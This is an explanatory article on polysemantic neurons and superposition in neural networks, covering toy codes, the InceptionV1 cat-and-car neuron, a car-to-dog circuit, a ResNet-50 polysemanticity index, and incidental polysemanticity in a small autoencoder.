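# Polysemantic neurons and distributed representations: how neural networks mix unrelated features and separate them again

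## Features, neurons and the four possible codes

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. One well-known neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Such neurons complicate mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. The simplest explanation of a network would list what each neuron stands for, but a neuron that responds to cats and cars doesn't stand for any single thing.

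The idea is older than the term, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compares two schemes. A local representation gives each entity its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. Either part of that second definition can hold without the other, since a neuron may carry several features that no other neuron carries, and a feature may occupy several neurons that carry nothing else.

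### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in a layer's output list. It multiplies each of the layer's inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The simplest is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights −1 and 2 and a bias of −0.5, the inputs 0.2 and 1.0 give −0.2 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −1.0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −1.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron's output is called its activation. It depends on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

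Papers differ slightly in what they call a neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) counts every output of the weighted sum. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) counts only the values just after the nonlinearity, which is the more useful definition for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers work on each position separately, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an MLP layer's contribution as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream at one position. The matrix W₁ typically turns h into a much longer list. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each entry separately, and the resulting entries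 are the neurons. W₂ converts this list back to the length of the stream, and the network adds the result to the stream.

A layer with d neurons produces d numbers for each input, so each input corresponds to a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space. With two neurons, this space is a plane.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "cat" or "the phrase social security". The field has no agreed definition stricter than that. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition: the structure that a researcher calls a feature has to predict the presence of a concept, and changing it has to change the behaviour connected with that concept. They also allow for concepts that have no natural human description. For mathematical purposes Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, start from a list of features with values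 f₁, f₂ and so on, and build the layer's activations as a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is a fixed list of numbers, one per neuron, and is the direction of its feature. If "cat" has the direction (1, 0.5), then a cat of strength 0.4 adds 0.4 to the first neuron and 0.2 to the second. Nearly all the theory of mixed neurons relies on the assumption that features are directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues collect counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and the *Polytope Lens* paper departs from it altogether.

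If features are directions, they have a reason to line up with neurons in an MLP layer because the nonlinearity treats each neuron separately. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. Apart from some quirks of the training algorithm, nothing makes the coordinates of the residual stream special in this way. One could rotate them all, adjust the weights that read from the stream and write to it, and get a network that computes the same thing. So it is reasonable to ask what neuron 7 of an MLP layer stands for, but coordinate 7 of the residual stream may well stand for nothing in particular.

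### Counting in both directions

In a layer, we can count the features that each neuron carries and the neurons that carry each feature. A neuron that carries one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that carries several unrelated features is polysemantic. A feature that only one neuron carries is a single-neuron feature, even if that neuron also carries other features. A feature that several neurons carry jointly is a distributed feature. The two counts are independent, so there are four combinations.

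| Features per neuron | Neurons per feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | One neuron for "red", another for "square" |
| One | Several | Three neurons that all respond to "dog" and to nothing else |
| Several | One | A neuron for a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels, neither of which has any other neuron |
| Several | Several | "Cat" on neurons 1 and 2, "car" on neurons 2 and 3, "boat" on neurons 1 and 3 |

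A real layer can contain all four codes at once. The Python and romance pairing comes from a hypothetical example in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which has a hundred such neurons. A text is rarely both a program and a love story, and the residual stream may already contain information about which one it is, so sharing neurons need not make the network mix up the two.

The two polysemantic rows behave very differently, and small numbers are enough to show it. Let each feature be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and put four features on two neurons:

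a₁ = x₁ + x₂
a₂ = x₃ + x₄

Each feature activates exactly one neuron, which it shares with one other feature. The activations are (1, 0) whether feature 1 or feature 2 is present alone. Because the two features have the same direction, the activations show that one of them is present but not which. Telling them apart requires information from outside the layer, such as the knowledge that the text is a program. Unequal weights help only under strict conditions. If each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), a₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each of the four combinations. But if feature 1 can also occur at double strength, it can produce the same activation as feature 2.

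Now put six features on four neurons and give each feature a different pair. There are exactly six pairs to hand out. Feature 1 gets neurons 1 and 2, feature 2 gets 1 and 3, feature 3 gets 1 and 4, feature 4 gets 2 and 3, feature 5 gets 2 and 4, and feature 6 gets 3 and 4:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
a₂ = x₁ + x₄ + x₅
a₃ = x₂ + x₄ + x₆
a₄ = x₃ + x₅ + x₆

Each neuron carries three features, one more than in the two-neuron code, so individual neurons are more ambiguous. An activation of 1 on the first neuron could come from any of three features. But feature 1 alone gives (1, 1, 0, 0), feature 2 alone gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and all six patterns differ, so a later layer can identify the feature from the combination of neurons.

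The code can become ambiguous when features occur together. Features 1 and 6 give (1, 1, 1, 1), as do features 2 and 5 and features 3 and 4, so these three cases can't be told apart from the activations. The other twelve pairs are all distinct; features 2 and 4, for example, give (1, 1, 2, 0). Counting the empty input, there are 22 ways to have at most two features present, and they produce 20 different sets of activations. Collisions become more common with three or four features present. A code like this therefore works only for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* states the general requirement as a chain of inequalities, in which the features active at one time are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons far fewer than the features, and the features far fewer than the patterns of active features. In the toy code, these four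 numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 22.

Both codes hold more features than they have neurons, which is usually called superposition. A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other (orthogonal), so with more features than neurons, some feature directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement of one feature also picks up some of another.

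Writers disagree about whether superposition always involves distributed features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes it as a subtype of distributed representation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* allows superposition with single-neuron features, which includes the two-neuron code, where four features share two neurons and each feature uses only one. Shi and colleagues adopt a different definition, which requires that every feature in the set overlap with another and that a single decoder be able to recover all of them to within a chosen error. The four-neuron code qualifies if its features are sparse enough. The two-neuron code, with equal weights and no outside information, does not, because when a₁ = 1 and features 1 and 2 are equally common, the decoder has only a 50% chance of choosing the right one. Under this stricter definition, some crowded neurons have lost information and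 are not an efficient code.

### Spreading an object and spreading a feature

The word "distributed" caused confusion long before anyone applied it to language models. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary in a debate among psychologists and neuroscientists, describes both terms as open to misinterpretation and a poor description of how neurons code. Much of the confusion comes from switching between how neurons represent objects and how they represent features.

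In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four ways for a set of neurons to represent coloured shapes. For example, four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. The local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object, and only one is active at a time. The semi-local code uses eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates two of them. In the semi-distributed code, the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. The high-distributed code numbers the sixteen objects in binary and needs only four neurons.

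From local to distributed codes, the number of neurons falls and more of them are active. *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, argues that this single scale combines two separate ways of saving neurons. The semi-local code uses composition, representing an object by several features that are active together. The four-neuron binary code uses superposition. Its features are the sixteen whole objects, packed onto four neurons, with no separate features for colour or shape.

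In the semi-local code, each feature has its own neuron, so a red square activates one neuron that represents only "red" and another that represents only "square". This code belongs in the top row of the table above, and its neurons are as easy to interpret as possible. It still counts as distributed by the 1986 definition, because the "red" neuron helps represent red squares, red circles and every other red thing. Hinton and colleagues described the active units of such a pattern as "microfeatures" of the item. A code that is distributed in this sense need not have polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated features such as cats and cars.

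The codes also differ in what a later layer can do with them. With the local code, a neuron in the next layer can use a weighted sum to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles and white circles. The semi-local code does not permit this, because both pairs activate the same four colour and shape neurons. It also cannot represent two objects at once without ambiguity, since a red circle with a blue square activates the same neurons as a blue circle with a red square. Its advantage is that whatever the network learns about "red" generalises to every red object, including combinations that never occurred in training. In the 1986 chapter's example, a network that represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns and learns that chimpanzees like onions automatically raises its estimate that gorillas do too. The same spillover is harmful when the items are unrelated,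 and Hinton and colleagues already called it interference.

The binary code can represent sixteen unrelated objects, but a weighted sum cannot pick out most colours or shapes from it. The code also cannot represent intermediate objects, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

Olah also claims that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination need all sixteen, so there is no room for a fifth. If exactly one feature is present at a time, the same patterns can represent sixteen features, though extracting them then takes a nonlinear operation. In general, m on-off neurons can represent m features that combine freely, or exponentially many in m that never combine. Most cases lie in between. When only a few features occur together, many combinations never come up, and their patterns can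 be used for other features. Thorpe's semi-distributed code can be read this way. In Olah's notation, neurons A and B together mean "green" and neurons D and E together mean "square", so colours are in superposition with other colours and shapes with other shapes, while any colour can still combine with any shape. This is a counting argument about idealised neurons, and the note reports no experiment. It does explain why the four-neuron code above worked for six features one at a time and began to fail when two were present together.

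All such classifications depend on what one counts as a feature, and a successful probe does not show what the features are. In the local code, for example, a researcher can train a linear probe, a simple weighted-sum classifier, to detect "red" from the sixteen neurons, because the probe only has to add up the four neurons for red objects. Yet Olah thinks it is wrong to say that the code has a feature for red. If "red" did count as a feature, it would be distributed over four neurons, and the same layer would move to a different row of the table.

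### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity when they find that the inputs that strongly activate a neuron have nothing in common. Superposition is an explanation of this observation, and it is a claim about a whole layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls polysemanticity local, because a single neuron is enough to establish it, and superposition global, because establishing it requires identifying more features than there are neurons.

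Deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic takes some judgement. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is probably a cutlery neuron, which the paper calls faceted, while one that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic. The difference is whether the things share a meaning, which the paper concedes is subjective at present. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects the model's behaviour with regard to both concepts, so a list of strongly activating inputs is not enough.

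Superposition implies polysemanticity, because if there are more features than neurons and each feature has at least one neuron, some neuron must have at least two features. But polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Random initialization can leave two features on one neuron while other neurons are unused, which is called incidental polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that methods for extracting interpretable features can succeed even without superposition.

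The cleanest counterexample is a rotation. Take two features and two neurons, so that there is no shortage of any kind, and set

a₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2
a₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Feature 1 alone gives about (0.71, 0.71), and feature 2 alone gives about (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features and each feature uses both neurons, so the code belongs in the bottom row of the table, next to the six features on four neurons. But the features don't interfere, because their directions are at right angles (their inner product is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0). A later layer can recover them exactly, as x₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and x₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2, whatever their values and however often they occur together, so they need not be sparse. Shi and colleagues use a 45-degree rotation like this to explain why they define superposition by the angles between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged, rather than by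 how mixed individual neurons look. Olah also mentions the rotated case, as a trivial sense of "distributed", but sets it aside.

We would expect to find such rotated codes in the residual stream. They are more surprising after a nonlinearity, where the rotation can cause information to be lost. If the two neurons above pass through a ReLU, feature 2 alone gives (0.71, 0), because the ReLU sets the negative activation to zero. Features 1 and 2 together at half strength also give (0.71, 0), so no later layer can separate the two cases. With one feature per neuron, the ReLU would have left any positive values unchanged. This is why we would expect features in MLP layers to line up with neurons if there is room for them, and why mixed neurons in those layers need an explanation that mixed coordinates in the residual stream do not.

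There is a second way to get mixed neurons without superposition, and it works in the presence of a ReLU. Suppose a layer has to multiply two independent quantities, x and y. ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly, but they can approximate a curve by straight segments, and multiplication reduces to two curves:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A network can therefore multiply x and y by learning one group of neurons that depend on x + y and another that depend on x − y, then subtracting the second group's result from the first's. One neuron in the first group might compute ReLU(x + y − 4), which equals 1 when x is 5 and y is 0, and also when x is 0 and y is 5. A researcher who varies one quantity at a time will find that this neuron responds to large x and to large y, and will classify it as polysemantic.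 The neurons mix x and y because the calculation needs sums and differences. A shortage of neurons cannot be the cause, since the network has more than two neurons to represent two quantities.

A neuron that responds to x + y might represent a single feature, the sum itself, and seem mixed only because the researcher listed x and y as separate properties. This probably explains some neurons that people have called polysemantic, particularly where the network uses a quantity they have no word for. It is much less convincing for a neuron that responds to dice and to poetry, because it is hard to think of a calculation that needs their sum.

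## An image classifier's neuron for cats and cars

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, responds to both cats and cars, which are hard to combine into one useful quantity. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into a thousand classes. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations. Researchers call this map a channel and usually treat it as one neuron. Neuron 55 of the layer mixed4e, or 4e:55 for short, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

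### Facets and mixtures

There are two common ways to find out what a neuron detects. One is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most, called its dataset examples. The other, called activation maximization or feature visualization, is to generate an image that activates the neuron strongly. A program starts from random noise, calculates how the colour of each pixel affects the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The goal is to maximize Φ(x) − R(x), where Φ(x) is the activation for image x and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. Without the penalty, the result is usually a noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognisable.

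Activation maximization tends to produce the same picture from every random start, which hides any other kinds of image the neuron responds to. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) looked for these other kinds in a close relative of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with eight layers. For each output neuron, they grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimization from each blurry average. The resulting pictures for the "grocery store" neuron included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park.

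Produce and shop fronts look nothing alike, but both belong to grocery stores, so this neuron is faceted like the cutlery neuron. In the two layers just before the output, Nguyen and colleagues found neurons that were harder to classify because they looked like amalgams of very different things. The picture generated for one neuron seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that activated that neuron most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. It might be a neuron for "something underwater" or a real amalgam, or the clustering might have failed to separate the groups. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other visualization methods, which didn't settle the question. They picked the examples by hand, so we can't tell from the paper how common such neurons are.

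### Two kinds of evidence for neuron 4e:55

*Feature Visualization* (2017) introduced a simpler way to get several pictures of one neuron. The method optimizes several images at once and adds to the objective a diversity term that grows as the images become less alike. For neuron 4e:55, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* credits this article and the work of Nguyen and colleagues as perhaps the first to explicitly identify neurons in image classifiers that respond to unrelated features.

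The diversity term can also introduce details that aren't needed to activate the neuron, such as stray eyes, so the pictures need checking against real photographs. For one neuron, a single optimized picture suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse pictures, some of which had no eyes, pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples broadly supported this reading, including a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

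Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argue that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars as separate features, not to some subtle property they share. The images optimized to activate the neuron show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Everything in these images is there because it raised the activation, so they are causal evidence about what drives the neuron. If the neuron detected only a pair of bright ovals, for example, optimization would be unlikely to produce whiskers in one image and a shiny car in another. Dataset examples are weaker evidence about causes, since a photograph of a car usually contains a road as well. But they show that the neuron responds to both cats and cars in ordinary photographs, which artificial images cannot show.

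Both methods focus on strong activations and can miss weaker ones. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a neuron that responded to the faces of a cat and a lion, although the nine photographs that activated it most strongly were all of human faces. In an earlier count, 31% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) included the whole range of activations and found about 85%. Some of this increase may not be mixing in the usual sense, because weak activations often come from an object's surroundings, such as the sky.

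*PURE* (2024) instead uses evidence from earlier layers to study neurons near the output of ResNet-50, another image classifier. For each neuron, it sorts the images that activate it most strongly into two groups, according to which parts of the earlier layers contributed to the activation, and treats each group as a separate virtual neuron. The groups are well separated for some neurons and hardly distinct for others. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) repeats some of *PURE*'s examples of mixed neurons, including one for lipstick and wild boars and another for hedge mazes and toy terriers.

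If two kinds of image reach a neuron by different routes, the neuron is less likely to detect something they have in common. But separate routes don't prove that the features are unrelated. Olah and colleagues trace a dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 that receives left-facing and right-facing heads through two separate pathways. This neuron is faceted, since both pathways detect dog heads.

All of this evidence is about what activates a neuron. The stricter, causal definition of polysemanticity also requires intervening on 4e:55 itself, which *Zoom In* does not report.

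*Feature Visualization* concludes that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. It also reports that random combinations of neurons often seem interpretable, but less often than individual neurons do. We would expect this in a layer with a privileged basis, where features line up imperfectly with neurons.

### From a car detector to dog detectors

Researchers have to follow a feature from layer to layer to find out whether other neurons also carry the features of a mixed neuron. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit, and one circuit they traced in InceptionV1 concerns cars.

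A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the earlier neuron's feature appears at a given position, it raises the later neuron's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The car neuron combines features from the previous layer in this way to form a clean detector, which responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

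The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, in particular dogs, instead of giving it a second clean detector. Because the car feature uses several neurons and each of them also represents dogs, the code belongs in the bottom row of the four-way table. Olah and colleagues named this superposition.

InceptionV1 had a clean car neuron in mixed4c, so it had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them again. Without that earlier neuron, we might suppose that the network couldn't separate the two, perhaps because it detected both by some common method. Olah and colleagues conclude from this order that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

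*Zoom In* suggests that the network mixes features to save neurons for more important tasks. A second car detector would use up a neuron that could do something else, and ImageNet requires the network to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. If the car feature shares neurons with dogs, it needs none of its own. A later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as dogs and cars don't appear together. Many features can share neurons this way, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

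The weights are good evidence that the car feature spreads out, since anyone can read them directly from the network. The evidence that the purpose is to save neurons is much weaker. Olah and colleagues hold that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, but they report no such edit for the car circuit. They also don't show a later layer recovering cars and dogs separately. For the curve detectors in an earlier layer, they give seven arguments, including a version of the circuit with every weight set by hand. The clean detector in mixed4c makes it unlikely that the network was unable to separate the two features, but training could still have put them on the same neurons by accident, without saving any neurons.

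*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) starts with a mixed neuron and looks for directions that separate its concepts. One neuron responded to apples, sports and a few images with a net-like pattern. The method grouped the images that activated this neuron most strongly and calculated a direction across the whole layer for each group. This gave two directions that each responded cleanly to one concept, which suggests that other neurons help to distinguish the concepts, as in the car circuit. However, the number of concepts found depends on a distance threshold the researcher chooses.

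Mixed neurons also make circuits harder to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations between features, and researchers can't examine them separately.

### Mixing in deeper layers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 increases with depth. Many neurons in the early layers correspond cleanly to features such as curves. The paper suggests that later features are rarer and therefore sparser, since nearly every photograph contains an edge but few contain a floppy ear. In the small networks trained for the paper, sparser features led to more mixing. However, the paper gives no count of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, and language models seem to have very mixed neurons in their earliest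 layers.

Nguyen and colleagues found no noticeable facets in the first two layers of their network and increasingly diverse ones from the third layer up. They attribute this to the invariance of later neurons, which respond to the same kind of object in many colours, poses and settings. Counting clusters among the images that strongly activate a neuron would therefore give higher counts in later layers even if those neurons mixed no unrelated features.

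Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure the trend. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and, for each neuron in two late blocks, layer3 and layer4, collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They then used CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. Their polysemanticity index is the product of three scores, each compared with a random baseline.

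| Score | What it measures | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| S | How cleanly the patches divide into two to five clusters | Random rotations of the CLIP vectors |
| Q | How well the clusters match the class labels of the photographs | Shuffled cluster assignments |
| D | How much better each cluster fits its best text description than its second best | Unrelated or shuffled descriptions |

S is an average of silhouette values. If a patch is at an average distance of 0.2 from the rest of its cluster and 0.8 from the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. The calibration turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a chance-level score and about 0.88 for a score two standard deviations above chance. A neuron at chance on all three scores gets 0.5³ = 0.125, and one two standard deviations above chance on all three gets about 0.68.

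The median score in layer4 was above the 75th percentile of layer3, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Gupta and Kumar also report that a real neuron would score higher than a randomised one about 99% of the time in layer4 and 94% in layer3.

A rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so it can't break up clusters, and S should be near chance for every neuron. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that S separates real from random perfectly in layer4, which the procedure they describe doesn't explain. D has a different weakness. It checks whether each cluster has a clear description but not whether the descriptions are unrelated, so a neuron for two breeds of dog could score well. D therefore doesn't reliably separate mixed neurons from faceted ones.

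The index might also rise with depth even if the amount of mixing stayed the same, because class labels and short descriptions fit objects better than textures. The highest-scoring neurons in layer3 responded to textures and patterns such as fur and latticework, while those in layer4 responded to things like dog faces and car wheels. The ranking of individual neurons is unstable too, since using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42.

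Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters affect the neurons. For each of ten high-scoring neurons in layer4, they replaced the patch of an image that activated the neuron most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron. Putting a matching patch elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position.

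The experiment shows that the content of a patch matters, but the drop in activation with patches from the other cluster counts somewhat against polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds to both cats and cars should remain active when a car replaces a cat. The neuron could still be polysemantic if the second feature activates it strongly but less than the first. Pasting patches from each cluster into images that leave the neuron inactive would be a more informative test, since it would show whether both activate it.

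## Two features on one neuron when neurons are plentiful

Incidental polysemanticity starts with a network's random initial weights. One neuron may happen to respond slightly more than any other to both dogs and aeroplanes. Training then strengthens the responses that are already useful, so the neuron can end up carrying both features even if the layer has enough neurons for each to have its own. Mixed neurons are usually explained by a shortage of neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) offer this second explanation in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and both could hold in the same network. Their earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), demonstrates the effect in a network simple enough to follow by hand.

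### A network that copies its input

The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input at its output. It has n inputs, each standing for one feature, and m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. Feature i has one weight for each hidden neuron, and this list of m weights, Wᵢ, is its encoding. The network uses the same weights again to get from the hidden neurons to the outputs. If W is the matrix with the encodings as its rows, the output for an input x is

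ReLU(W Wᵀx)

The network has no biases and applies a ReLU only to its outputs. The training data contain one feature at a time, always at strength 1. When feature i is present, the hidden activations are its encoding Wᵢ, and output j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). A perfect copy has 1 at output i and 0 everywhere else. This requires every encoding to have length 1 and every pair of different encodings to have an inner product Wᵢ·Wⱼ of zero or less. Giving each feature its own neuron would achieve this.

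Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations. Added up over all features, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

Here ‖Wᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared weights of feature i, and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Each of the three terms changes the weights differently during training. The formulas below omit a constant factor of 4, which only rescales λ and time.

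| Force | Push on Wᵢ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feature benefit | (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ | Brings the encoding to length 1 |
| Interference | −Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ | Drives apart encodings with a positive inner product |
| Regularization | −λ sign(Wᵢ) | Shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate |

### How a feature settles on one neuron

At the start, each feature has small random weights on all the hidden neurons. Feature benefit makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, while regularization shrinks large and small weights equally fast. Ignoring interference, a weight of size w changes at the rate (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ, so it grows if w is above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) and shrinks to zero if w is below it.

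The length of an encoding changes slowly compared with its individual weights, so the two forces must roughly balance over the whole encoding. This puts the threshold at the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of their sizes. For a feature with three weights left, of sizes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.98/1.6, or about 0.61, and only the largest weight is above it. As the smaller weights disappear, the threshold rises towards 1, and the feature ends up on a single neuron.

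*Incidental polysemanticity* also estimates how long this takes. Once the decline has begun, a feature has about 1/(λt)² nonzero weights left after training time t. With 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, about 100 weights would remain at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000.

When neurons are plentiful, interference between features matters little at first. The inner product of two random encodings is typically about 1/√m, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. Which neuron comes to represent a feature therefore depends mainly on that feature's initial weights, and the neuron with the largest one is the most likely. This part of the argument is informal, because Lecomte and his co-authors had no formula for how often the largest weight stays the largest when interference from another feature can reduce it.

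### Sharing by opposite sign

Two features may have their largest weight on the same neuron. What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights. If feature 1 ends up with a weight of +1 and feature 2 with −1, the network can still copy either of them perfectly:

| Features present | Hidden activation | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 |
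| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training data never include the last row. The first two rows have no error, and the L1 penalty is λ per feature, the same as if each feature had its own neuron. Sharing therefore does not increase the loss, and none of the three forces moves the features onto separate neurons.

If both weights were +1, either feature alone would give 1 at both outputs. Interference prevents this during training. Suppose the weights have grown to 0.8 and 0.4. Interference shrinks the larger weight at a rate of 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 and the smaller one at a rate of 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.256. The smaller weight shrinks twice as fast and soon reaches zero, and its feature ends up on another neuron. Sometimes both weights reach zero.

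Same-sign sharing can survive if no other neuron is available. Shi and colleagues mention a calculation by Tom McGrath for a similar network with two features, one hidden neuron and no L1 penalty. If both features matter and are often present, their weights can both settle near 0.71. Since 0.71² is about 0.5, each output is the average of the two features, which is a reasonable guess when they are usually present together.

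### How many neurons end up shared

The expected number of shared neurons follows from a short calculation. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The chance that both features in a pair have their largest initial weight on the same neuron is 1/m, and the chance that these weights have opposite signs is 1/2. The product is

n(n − 1)/(4m)

This counts first choices only, although many features lose their first choice when m is close to n. A second way of counting suggests that the formula still works there. In this model a neuron can carry at most two features, one with each sign, so m neurons offer 2m places. If the n features end up in random places, the expected number of neurons with both places taken is n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)), which is almost the same. For 256 features the first formula gives:

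| Hidden neurons | Expected shared neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63.75 | 25% |
| 4,096 | 3.98 | 0.1% |
| 65,536 | 0.25 | 0.0004% |

In the first row, about 64 neurons would carry two features, 128 would carry one, and 64 would carry none, even though there are as many neurons as features. In the last row, most trained networks would have no shared neurons.

The experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden neurons, so they cover the first two rows but not the third. The counts fell as width increased, in line with n²/m, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Almost all the features had settled completely, since the final weights were all zero or close to 1 or −1.

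Doubling the width only halves the expected number of shared neurons, so accidental sharing disappears slowly. For 256 features, the expected number doesn't fall to one until the layer has about 16,000 neurons. But at 4,096 neurons, only about 8 of the 256 features share a neuron. In this model, accidental sharing is therefore common only if the number of neurons is fairly close to the number of features. It also can't produce a neuron with five meanings, because there are only two signs.

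### When both features are present

If features 1 and 2 occur together, their contributions to the hidden activation cancel, leaving the same activation as an empty input. No later layer could then recover either feature from this neuron. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on training data in which features never occur together. The reader predicted that features would share neurons much less if they occurred independently, and probably not at all if they were common enough and training went on long enough.

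Lecomte and his co-authors replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, and that they expected the winner-take-all dynamic to usually dominate. They agreed that someone should measure the effect. The training data in their experiments do not settle the question.

The effect of the cancellation depends on how often it happens. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent features, each present with probability p, that share a neuron with opposite signs. The network makes an error only when both are present, which has probability p². For p = 0.01, that is one input in 10,000, and the readout explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. For p = 0.3, it explains only about 57%. Two separate neurons would avoid these errors, so separating the features has a benefit when a network has neurons to spare, but a very small one if the features are rare.

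A network may fail to separate two features even when separate neurons would give it a lower loss. Suppose features 1 and 2 already share a neuron, and feature 1 acquires a small weight ε on an unused neuron. When both features are present, the hidden activations are now 0 and ε, and output 1 rises from 0 to ε². The L1 penalty for feature 1 rises by λε. If ε is small enough, the penalty grows by more than the error falls, so training pushes the new weight back to zero. The network is stuck in a local optimum, where every small change raises the loss although a large one would lower it. This supports the reply for features that already share a neuron, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because features that occur together might have been assigned to separate neurons earlier in training.

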